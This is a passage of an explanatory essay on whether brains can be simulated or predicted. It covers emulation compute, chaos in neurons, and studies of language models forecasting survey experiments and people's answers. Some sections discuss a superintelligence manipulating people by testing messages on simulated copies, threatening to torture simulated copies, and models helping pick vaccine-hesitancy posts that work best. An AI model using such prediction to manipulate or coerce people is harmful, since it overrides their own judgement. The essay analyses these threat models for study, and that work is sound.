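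Actual brain models are far behind what the hardware allows. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but models of it reproduce only particular behaviours. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and under a third when it crawls. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the complete wiring of a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons. When the researchers fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies. But most of the simulated neurons were inactive, and the model couldn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and models of its brain still cover only single regions. One of them simulates 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

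The closest thing to a simulation of a human brain is a model from Fudan University with 86 billion neurons, which ran on about 14,000 chips. The researchers inferred its wiring from brain scans about a million times coarser than a cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. They trained the model to predict how participants would rate emotional images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. Because it needed training for the task, this is closer to learned prediction than to getting the answer by simulating a particular person's brain.

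The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, simulating Maria's week of deliberation would take at least 15 months, so the simulation would finish long after she had given the hospital in Bristol her answer.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons as plausible within the decade. Schons, who helped write that report, expects a human brain emulation within a few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, but it isn't independent evidence because it discusses the same report.

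### The scan, the cells and the world outside

Simulating Maria requires measurements of her own brain. To map the wiring of a brain, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Maria's brain couldn't be mapped this way while she was alive to decide about the job. Functional MRI works on living people, but at a resolution of one cubic millimetre it averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and its signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be feasible. A superintelligence might find a new method, but more computing power alone wouldn't provide one.

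Even a dead brain is extremely hard to map. Scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least 2 × 10^21 bytes. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre. Software traced its neurons, and experts then spent more than 3.5 hours on each one they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 150 million people a year of full-time work. AI is quickly reducing the time this takes, and one recent system reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast.

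A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each cell behaves. That depends on details such as its receptors and ion channels, which electron microscopes reveal little about. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, which researchers normally set by comparing the model with recordings of living cells. They can infer some of these numbers from structure. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger.

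Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates cover only running a model, because nobody has good figures for how much computing it takes to fit one. Both kinds of model also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Without them, a simulated Maria could talk to her sister on Tuesday but would not remember the conversation on Thursday, when she has to decide.

She would also need a body, or at least a source of sensations and hormones and a way to act. Experts disagree about how closely it would have to match her real one. People can lose limbs or organs and remain recognisably themselves, so a generic body might be good enough for predicting a career decision.

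Her surroundings are harder to simulate because they include other people. If Maria's choice depends on the call to her sister, the simulator must also predict what the sister will say. Simulating the sister fully would require scanning her too, and she may have talked it over first with someone else, who would also need to be simulated. In practice, the simulator would probably use a learned predictor for everyone but Maria, and any mistake about the sister could then change the simulated Maria's decision.

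### A one-minute decision

Suppose, though, that the simulator has a perfect scan and everything else it needs, and that Maria decides in one minute. At 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating that minute takes 60 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP.

The learned predictor in this estimate is a language model that uses 10^11 parameters (learned numbers) to process each *token*, a word or part of a word. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so reading 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Those tokens amount to around 7,500 words, enough for one of Park and colleagues' interviews and a question about the job offer.

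| Speed needed to simulate the brain | FLOP for one minute | Compared with the language model | Simulated time for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^14 | 0.3 times | 200 seconds |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^16 | 30 times | 2 seconds |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^18 | 3,000 times | 0.02 seconds |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 30 million times | 2 millionths of a second |

A learned predictor may not always take less computation than a simulated brain. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the simulation takes less.

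That advantage disappears if the decision takes longer, because only the simulation needs more compute for each extra second it covers. Simulating a week of Maria's life would take 3,000 times as much compute as the language model if simulating her brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s, and 300,000 times as much if it takes 10^15. The gap would be narrower if the language model reasoned at length before answering, since writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about another 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

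A single run of the simulation also shows only one of Maria's possible decisions. If chance events in her brain could tip the decision, the simulator needs about 2,500 runs for a good estimate of the probability that she accepts. Even at 10^13 FLOP/s, those runs would take 750 times as much computation as the language model, which can give a probability after reading the text once.

But the two outputs differ in accuracy. A faithful simulation might even produce the wording of her email, while the language model gives only a rough probability. The ratios in the table therefore compare the resources needed to produce two different outputs.

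They also leave out training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. With 10^13 tokens, training this model would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three billion times the compute for one prediction. Training it only to predict Maria's decision would take 100 million times as much compute as simulating her for a minute at 10^15 FLOP/s. The model would use less compute overall than such simulations after about 100 million predictions. If it made one prediction for everyone on Earth, training would add only about 40 per cent to the compute for each. In practice, developers train such models for many other purposes too. A simulator could likewise reuse its rules for how types of cell behave, but it would need a new scan for every person.

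### Eight billion people

Predicting one decision by each of eight billion people would take the language model 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Simulating one minute of each of their lives would take 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. If the world's AI computing capacity in 2026 is roughly equivalent to 30 million H100 chips, it can supply 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s with every chip working at full speed.

| Method | Total FLOP | Time on all the chips |
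|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.6 × 10^25 | 9 minutes |
| Simulation at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain | 4.8 × 10^24 | 3 minutes |
| Simulation at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.4 hours |
| Simulation at 10^17 FLOP/s per brain | 4.8 × 10^28 | 19 days |

These times include only arithmetic, and memory limits make the simulations much slower. If each brain occupies 20,000 chips, as Schons estimates, 30 million chips can hold only 1,500 brains at once. Even if each simulation ran as fast as a real brain, simulating one minute of life for each of eight billion people would take about ten years.

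Simulating humanity for longer is impractical with this hardware. Even with unlimited memory, simulating a year of everyone's life would take about 270 years at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. The result would be only one of many possible years, and it would leave out the weather, the crops and everything else outside people's heads. The language model could make 100 predictions a day about each person, or one every ten waking minutes, and it would finish the whole year's predictions in about seven and a half months.

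Gathering the information would be harder than either calculation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows the cost of mapping a brain's wiring falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost $86 billion. Paying everyone on Earth the $60 that Park and colleagues paid their participants would cost $480 billion, about as much as mapping six brains.

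## Chaos in the brain and the limits of measurement

Any map of Maria's brain would contain small errors. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. A system can be chaotic even if it follows fixed rules with no randomness. If Maria's brain is chaotic, a simulation based on the map will diverge from the real brain, however fast the computer is.

### How much a better measurement buys

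Let d0 be the error in the measured starting state. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about d0 e^(t/T). Here T is the *Lyapunov time*, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size D. Setting d0 e^(t/T) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = T ln(D/d0)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the measurement adds the same amount, 2.3 T, to the horizon. Suppose T is one day and a forecaster's instruments allow useful forecasts up to a week ahead. Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend this to about two weeks, and instruments a million times as precise to about three.

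The best-known example is the weather. Heninger and Johnson estimate that it can be predicted about ten days ahead, after which detailed simulations do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. According to an article in *Physics Today*, the popular explanation for this limit is not quite correct. In that explanation, a butterfly in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas, and the idea comes from a three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz built in 1963.

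In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones because small eddies change faster, whereas the formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this difference could keep the horizon finite however small the measurement errors. Suppose that measuring eddies down to half the previous size adds one day to the forecast, and that each further halving adds 63 per cent as much as the one before, roughly as the standard theory of turbulence implies. Even infinitely many halvings would then add only 2.7 days in total.

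### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball bounces among them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disc of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the balls' paths diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

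Twelve bounces multiply an error in the ball's starting position by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than a disc's radius. A ball predicted to hit the next disc in the centre would miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error is 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
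| Width of an atom | 12 |
| 6 × 10^-18 metres | 22 |

Each thousandfold improvement therefore adds about four bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects than for light ones. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it allows a sideways error as small as roughly 6 × 10^-18 metres, the last row of the table. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces for any intelligence is too low in principle, because it assumes that the uncertainty principle rules out measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. But a measurement 17 million times as precise would raise the limit by only ten bounces. In practice, rough surfaces and the vibration of atoms in the discs would spoil the forecast sooner.

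### The argument from pinballs to people

In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson look for chaos in the nervous system. Single neurons can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically, depending on the conditions. In connected brain cells from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In whole-brain recordings during an epileptic seizure, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The corresponding Lyapunov times, in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7, are about 1.4 times as long.

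The same tissue can switch between order and chaos. A retina responds to a slowly flashing light in the same way each time. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash. Above 12 it repeats only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the animal smells something it has learned to recognise.

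The evidence for chaos in the normal activity of the whole human brain is much less clear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up irregular signals, and researchers disagree about whether the irregularity comes from chaos or noise.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. If the Lyapunov time is half a second and the copy is accurate to one part in ten billion, the horizon is 23 Lyapunov times, or more than 11 seconds. But the difference hardly matters for Maria's decision, because simulating her brain accurately for a week at that rate of error growth would require a measurement correct to more than 500,000 decimal places.

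Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence can't remove this limit, because some uncertainty about atoms always remains. But this uncertainty affects behaviour only if every scale in between passes it on, from atoms to proteins, from proteins to neurons, and from neurons to the whole brain. Engineers design computer chips to break such a chain. Atoms in a chip move at random, but the circuits push every voltage back towards 0 or 1, so the program runs the same way each time. Heninger and Johnson think no scale in the brain reliably blocks randomness like this. They admit that the chain is hard to demonstrate and call it likely only for some parts of the brain in some circumstances.

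### What happens after one extra spike

Researchers can test the middle of this chain by making a single neuron fire and watching what follows. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those caused 28 more, the whole brain would soon be firing, so something must limit the growth. Neuroscience News' *Keeping the Excitement Under Control* describes one candidate, a damping of the signal that researchers observed after a single spike in an intact network.

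In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025), Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues used light to make single neurons fire in awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other neurons they recorded were firing more. From the activity of those other neurons alone, a computer could identify, about 60 per cent of the time, which of up to ten cells the light had triggered. But this information faded quickly once the stimulation stopped. The experiment shows that a tiny disturbance spreads widely, but not whether it changes what the mouse does.

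Researchers can rewind a simulated brain to see what it would have done without the extra spike, which they can't do with a living one. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex in fine detail. They saved the state of the model and restarted it twice, changing only the random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs were more than halfway to being as different as two unrelated runs. With the noise switched off, adding one spike to one neuron also made the runs diverge, though more slowly. A current that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond made them diverge too.

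Most of the noise in this model came from synapses, which often fail to pass on a spike. Such failures are a more basic obstacle to prediction than measurement error. If real synapses also fail at random, restarting Maria's brain twice from exactly the same state would produce two different courses of activity. A simulation that diverges from her brain could then be as faithful as a second run of the brain itself.

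Sensory input made part of the simulated cortex much more reliable. When Nolte and colleagues fed the model signals recorded from a rat's moving whiskers, a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run, although the model's detailed state still diverged as fast as before. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports similar stretches of precise firing in a simpler chaotic network.

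Other models are not chaotic. In the networks of *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), sufficiently small errors shrink instead of growing, even though the neurons fire irregularly. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, found that how chaotic a network is can depend on how abruptly each neuron starts to fire. As they made the start more abrupt, constant chaos gave way to long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of chaos in between, and in some networks the chaos eventually disappeared. The statistics of the firing hardly changed. Engelken and colleagues think real cortex has these short bursts of chaos. If so, a simulation might stay close to the original for a while and then diverge suddenly.

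Irregular firing therefore doesn't prove chaos, as *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) also points out, and this weakens the evidence from human recordings. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* reports signs of chaos in a substantial share of more than 1,800 neurons from memory areas, with slower divergence during a memory task. But according to *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, researchers can measure degrees of chaos with some certainty only in simulations, because noise can distort the tests. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (Masquelier, 2013) argues that neurons may be less variable than they look, since experimenters often can't control for things like attention. The safest reading is that the exact pattern of spikes in much of the cortex is probably unpredictable beyond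 a short time, while the link from spikes to decisions remains an open question.

### Steady behaviour from unsteady neurons

Brains can get reliable results from unreliable neurons by averaging. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their noise is independent, the noise in their average is a tenth as large as in one neuron (1/√100). *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes a common view that the brain pools signals from groups of about this size. It adds that neurons often share some of their noise, which averaging can't remove. If the correlation between each pair is 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces the noise only to about a third, and adding a million more would hardly reduce it further.

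Chaos can also leave a signal intact. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* presents a model network whose spikes are chaotic, but many different spike patterns carry the same information and the network corrects its own errors. RIKEN (2024), the Japanese research institute, describes a chaotic network that estimates where an object is. The neurons fire in an irregular order, but over time each location's neuron fires roughly in proportion to the probability that the object is there.

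Habits can stay the same while the neural activity behind them changes. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) studied mice performing tasks they had learned. The activity that represented the mice's position and movement kept changing over days and weeks, with no obvious change in behaviour. But in *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, neurons in the motor cortex of trained mice kept very similar activity patterns over several weeks. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* treats the stability of individual neurons as unresolved. Either way, somebody who has watched Maria order fish for years may predict her next meal well even if the neural activity behind her choice has changed.

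Coarse measurements may also capture departures from habit, so a predictor could use them without following every neuron. *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex* (Wei, Inagaki and colleagues, 2019) related large-scale features of activity in the frontal cortex of mice to differences in the animals' behavior from trial to trial. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* found that much of the apparent noise in the visual areas of young zebrafish tracked how vigorously the fish was moving its tail.

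The noise that survives averaging matters most when a decision is close. Suppose Maria accepts if her reasons for going, minus her reasons for staying, plus some random noise, exceed zero. If the two sets of reasons balance, she accepts half the time. If the reasons for going are ahead by one standard deviation of the noise, she accepts 84 per cent of the time, and if they are ahead by three, 99.9 per cent. Somebody who knows how strong her reasons are can predict her choice in the last case almost perfectly, however chaotic her neurons are.

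### Climate without weather

Long-run frequencies can be predictable even when individual events are not. One example is the sequence made by starting with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. On average, an error doubles at each step, so a starting error of one ten-millionth makes the forecast useless after about 23 steps. But from almost any starting point, the number is below 0.25 exactly one third of the time in the long run. Someone with an imperfect measurement of the starting number can't say whether the thousandth number will be below 0.25, but a forecast of a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated.

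Climate is predictable in a similar way. A forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next November, but can say how often it rains there in November. AI Impacts suggests the same may be true of people. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place and using rules of thumb, and beyond the Lyapunov time these methods may work better than simulating every neuron.

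That comparison underrates simulation if it assumes a single run. After the horizon, one run is effectively a random draw from the possible outcomes. Its squared error is on average twice that of predicting the long-run mean. Running the simulation many times from slightly different starting states and averaging the results removes this disadvantage. If the model is accurate, the runs can also cover a situation with no past records, such as Maria's first offer from another city.

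Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos that are harder to predict. One occurs in *multistable* systems, which can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. A slightly different conversation with her sister might leave Maria determined to stay in Leeds, and everything she did for the next month would follow from that. A forecaster who can't tell which way the conversation will go can still give each pattern a probability, but the forecast will be vaguer.

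In *non-stationary* chaos, the probabilities themselves change unpredictably. If pharmacists like Maria accepted 60 per cent of such offers last year and accept 30 per cent this year, a forecaster who relies on last year's records will predict twice the actual rate. New data can correct this year's figure, but if the drift is chaotic, nobody can predict the figure ten years ahead. AI Impacts makes no strong claim that human behaviour drifts this way, and most of the survey answers that Park and colleagues collected held steady for at least two weeks.

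### Planning in a chaotic world

Critics object that the argument seems to prove too much. Planning requires prediction, but chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them for long. If that were enough to stop a superintelligence from outwitting people, it would also stop people from building bridges or winning elections. People do manage to plan, so what matters is how much predictable structure they have missed so far, and chaos theory doesn't settle that.

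AI Impacts partly answers this by limiting the claim. Some of what people do doesn't depend on chaotic parts of the brain, and some of the chaos has predictable statistics. Heninger and Johnson think intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic surroundings. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson consider this unlikely. They do rule out stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI's factories being built. No mind could foresee such a chain, and the objections don't refute this conclusion.

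Pinball is also a poor example of a low limit on skill. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the discs, where the motion is chaotic, so they don't need to predict the ball's path beyond the limit of 12 bounces. Someone who wanted only a high score might also hold the ball with a magnet or open the machine and change the counter.

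A player could keep the ball among the discs by correcting its path as it moves. Suppose a camera and a magnet can bring the ball back to within one micrometre of the intended path before each bounce. The error grows to about five micrometres by the next disc, the magnet corrects it again, and the ball can continue for thousands of bounces. If the magnet acted only after every sixth bounce, the error would reach 1.6 cm, nearly the radius of a disc. Control therefore needs only short forecasts, but it needs a new one for each correction, and each correction must come before the error grows too large. People balance a broom on one hand in the same way, without knowing where the hand will be in a minute.

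AI Impacts accepts that a chaotic system can be controllable and asks what controlling a brain would take. If noise from atoms inside the brain affects behaviour, complete control would require precise microscopic inputs to the brain more than once a second. If some intermediate scale filters out that noise, the remaining uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which others may be able to influence.

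But the hospital manager in Bristol only wants Maria to take the job, and he doesn't need complete control of her brain for that. If she tells him on Wednesday that her mother is ill, he can offer her two days a week at home, even though he didn't foresee the problem. He gets feedback from what she says over minutes and days, and he can ignore nearly everything her neurons do in between.

Chaos is a more serious obstacle to a manipulator who needs one exact response than to one who only needs better odds. AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence couldn't manipulate people by testing messages on simulations of them if such simulations are impossible. It certainly couldn't script a conversation word for word. But suppose the simulated Maria accepts in 62 per cent of runs after one message and 55 per cent after another. If the model gets the odds right, the first message is the better choice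 even if no run matches the real conversation.

AI Impacts also doubts threats by a superintelligence to simulate you many times and torture the copies unless you obey, because the copies might not be good enough. But the threat doesn't require a copy to keep matching you. A copy that starts with your memories may be unable to tell that it is a copy, even after its thoughts diverge from yours.

Influence through feedback works only while contact lasts. If small events keep pushing Maria's thinking in new directions, a weekend with her sister could undo a week of careful persuasion, so the manager would do better to have her sign the contract by Friday.

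## Experiments on predicting groups and individuals with language models

So far, language models have been much better at predicting what works on average than at predicting individuals. Several research teams have tested both kinds of prediction by comparing simulated answers with those of real people. The manager in Bristol has to persuade one particular pharmacist. A recruiter who writes to ten thousand pharmacists has an easier task in one respect, because the recruiter only needs to predict which letter will bring in the most applications, not who will apply.

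### Predicting the results of experiments

The study of 70 experiments that Bickley describes appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments were all *preregistered*, meaning that researchers put their plans on record before running them. Together they had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

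Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted an effect by describing an imaginary American to GPT-4, adding the text that participants in one condition had read, and asking how this person would answer the survey question. They did this for a representative mix of imaginary people in each condition and compared the average answers. For example, if simulated readers of a letter offering a relocation bonus rate a job at 62 out of 100 on average, and simulated readers of the standard letter rate it at 58, the predicted effect of the bonus is 4 points.

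The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported the same correlation for a slightly different set of effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

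GPT-4 might have repeated published results from its training text instead of predicting them. So Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online before the model's training data ended, and the correlation was still high. Some of these studies may resemble older ones, but GPT-4 can't simply have repeated their results.

GPT-4 was worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, report a calibration slope of 0.56, so when GPT-4 predicted one effect to be 10 points larger than another, the real difference averaged 5.6 points. But when Hou and Wang compared pairs of conditions in the same experiments, GPT-4 predicted a larger effect than the real one in only 52.9 per cent of cases. These findings are compatible if most of the exaggeration is in the largest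 predictions. In a separate collection of psychology and management experiments, GPT-4 predicted a larger effect than the real one 68.4 per cent of the time.

Someone who knew the slope could shrink each prediction to match, but the right correction varies between sets of experiments. Park and colleagues' simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large, so they would need to be shrunk much more. Part of that excess arises because the study measured effects relative to the variation among people, and simulated people vary too little.

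Language models also have trouble predicting *interactions*, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when a relocation bonus matters more to people with children. Hou and Wang cite tests in which three models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in psychology and management experiments, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. A persuader who wants to match messages to people has to predict interactions.

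Ashokkumar and colleagues got a weaker result, a correlation of 0.39 across 606 effects, on 15 *megastudies*, experiments that each test many treatments against the same outcome. Pooled forecasts from experts did about as well, so these effects may be harder to predict. One possible reason is that the treatments in a megastudy all target the same outcome, so their effects differ less than those of treatments from unrelated experiments.

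Even a correlation of 0.39 is useful to someone choosing among many messages. Suppose the recruiter has 20 letters and sends the one with the highest predicted effect. If predicted and real effects both follow a bell curve, that letter will beat the average letter by, on average, 39 per cent as much as the best letter would. With a correlation of 0.85, the figure would be 85 per cent.

This also applies to harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone find the most effective existing ones.

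### When realistic answers give the wrong effect

Researchers who simulate a new experiment have no real effects to compare with their predictions, so they often check instead whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether simulations that do well on this check also predict effects accurately.

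An invented example shows why they might not. A real campaign raises average support for a policy from 60 to 63 out of 100. One simulation gives 70 without the campaign and 73 with it, so both averages are 10 points too high but the 3-point effect is right. Another gives 60 and 66, which are much closer to the real averages but double the effect. Subtracting one average from the other removes an error only if it is the same in both.

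Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views. On a 100-point scale, the models were wrong by 24 to 26 points per person on average. Two simple regression methods, which learned from real participants' answers, were wrong by 23 to 24. The models' estimates of how much the messages and exercises changed people's answers were wrong by about 9 points, while the regressions' estimates were wrong by about 4. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was 0.10.

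Making the answers more realistic could even make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from six similar people, the individual predictions improved, but the predicted effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Asking the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour improved the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations, though it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. Anyone choosing between these methods by individual answers would have picked the one that made the predicted effects worse.

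These results are compatible with the *Nature* study. Li and Ji measured how far each predicted effect was from the real one, so a model that ranked the 11 treatments perfectly but doubled every effect could still score badly. They also used small models, and the regressions had the advantage of being fitted to real answers. Two more experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between how realistic a model's answers were and how accurately it predicted effects, but all three experiments were about climate change.

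### Digital twins of 1,784 people

Ashokkumar and colleagues simulated imaginary people, so nobody could compare each simulation with a real person. Peng and colleagues built digital twins of 1,784 real Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, about 128,000 characters per person. The same people then took part in 19 new preregistered studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

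To find out how much the personal data helped, Peng and colleagues also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, education and political party, and with no personal data.

| Information about the person | Accuracy by distance | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
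| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not measurably more accurate than the versions with 14 facts, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The model with no personal data achieved 88 per cent of the full twins' improvement over random answers. Personal data improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but 0.197 is still low. If the answers follow a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Other models and settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at most.

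The correlation was higher for questions about personality, reasoning and conflict, and lower for questions about politics and those on which people want to make a good impression.

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic differences between the twins' answers and those of real people:

- *Insufficient individuation*: the twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
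- *Stereotyping*: the twins' answers were closest of all to those of the versions with only demographic facts, which suggests that they relied heavily on what is typical of someone's age, education or party.
- *Representation bias*: the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious habits.
- *Ideological bias*: the twins' answers showed more trust in other people and in technology, including more acceptance of employers who use algorithms to hire.
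- *Hyper-rationality*: the twins gave correct answers to factual questions that many people got wrong, and were more likely to make the choice that a textbook would call rational.

The twins were more likely to reproduce human biases if an experiment was famous. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this *default effect* strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because GPT-4.1's training text included descriptions of the classic. Tests that rely on well-known experiments can therefore make a model look better than it is.

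### Why other studies look better

Twins of people from the same sample had looked more promising in an earlier test. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) originally collected the 500 answers from 2,058 Americans. They held back 88 questions, mainly from classic experiments on errors of judgement and from a study of buying decisions, and had the twins predict the answers. The twins' predictions were 71.7 per cent accurate. When the people answered the same questions again, their second answers predicted their first with 81.7 per cent accuracy, so the twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the people.

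The twins' score in this encouraging test was slightly lower than the 0.748 in Peng and colleagues' disappointing one. The tests used different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of baseline explains much of the difference in tone. Toubia and colleagues compared the twins only with random guessing, which scored 59.2 per cent. That is already 72 per cent of what people achieved. They didn't test a model that had only demographic facts, so we can't tell from their result how much the rest of the 500 answers helped.

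The twins also failed to reproduce several classic results, often because nearly all of them gave the same answer. In one experiment, people estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and their estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The twins did not show this effect, because 98.8 per cent of them gave the correct answer, 54. In another, about 45 per cent of people refused a vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the disease, but only 4 per cent of the twins did.

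Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations had a similar main result. In the first version of the study, the simulations matched participants' original answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The latest version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, does slightly better, as the first two rows of the table below show.

These ratios don't account for how well simple methods do, so the last column shows each simulation's improvement over a simple baseline as a share of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

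| Information about the person | Simulation | People's second answers | Simple baseline | Ratio to second answers | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 79.5% | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 79.5% | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 92% | 67% |
| Toubia and colleagues' questionnaires | 71.7% | 81.7% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 88% | 56% |

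Personal information did help in Park and colleagues' study, though. Their simulations scored 60.4 per cent with only demographic facts, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Adding both interviews and surveys raised the score by 12.4 points. A conventional statistical model did about as well (72.6 per cent), but it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, and the simulations were not.

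Peng and colleagues' twins gained only 0.2 of a point over demographic facts, and part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' result comes from how the two teams scored answers. Suppose Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and personal data moves the prediction from 4 to 5. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey, so their score would rise from 0 to 100 per cent. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so theirs would rise only from 83 to 100 per cent.

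Peng and colleagues point to another difference in measurement. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported a correlation much higher than 0.197, but it calculated that correlation across questions for each person. A generic set of answers can also score well on this measure.

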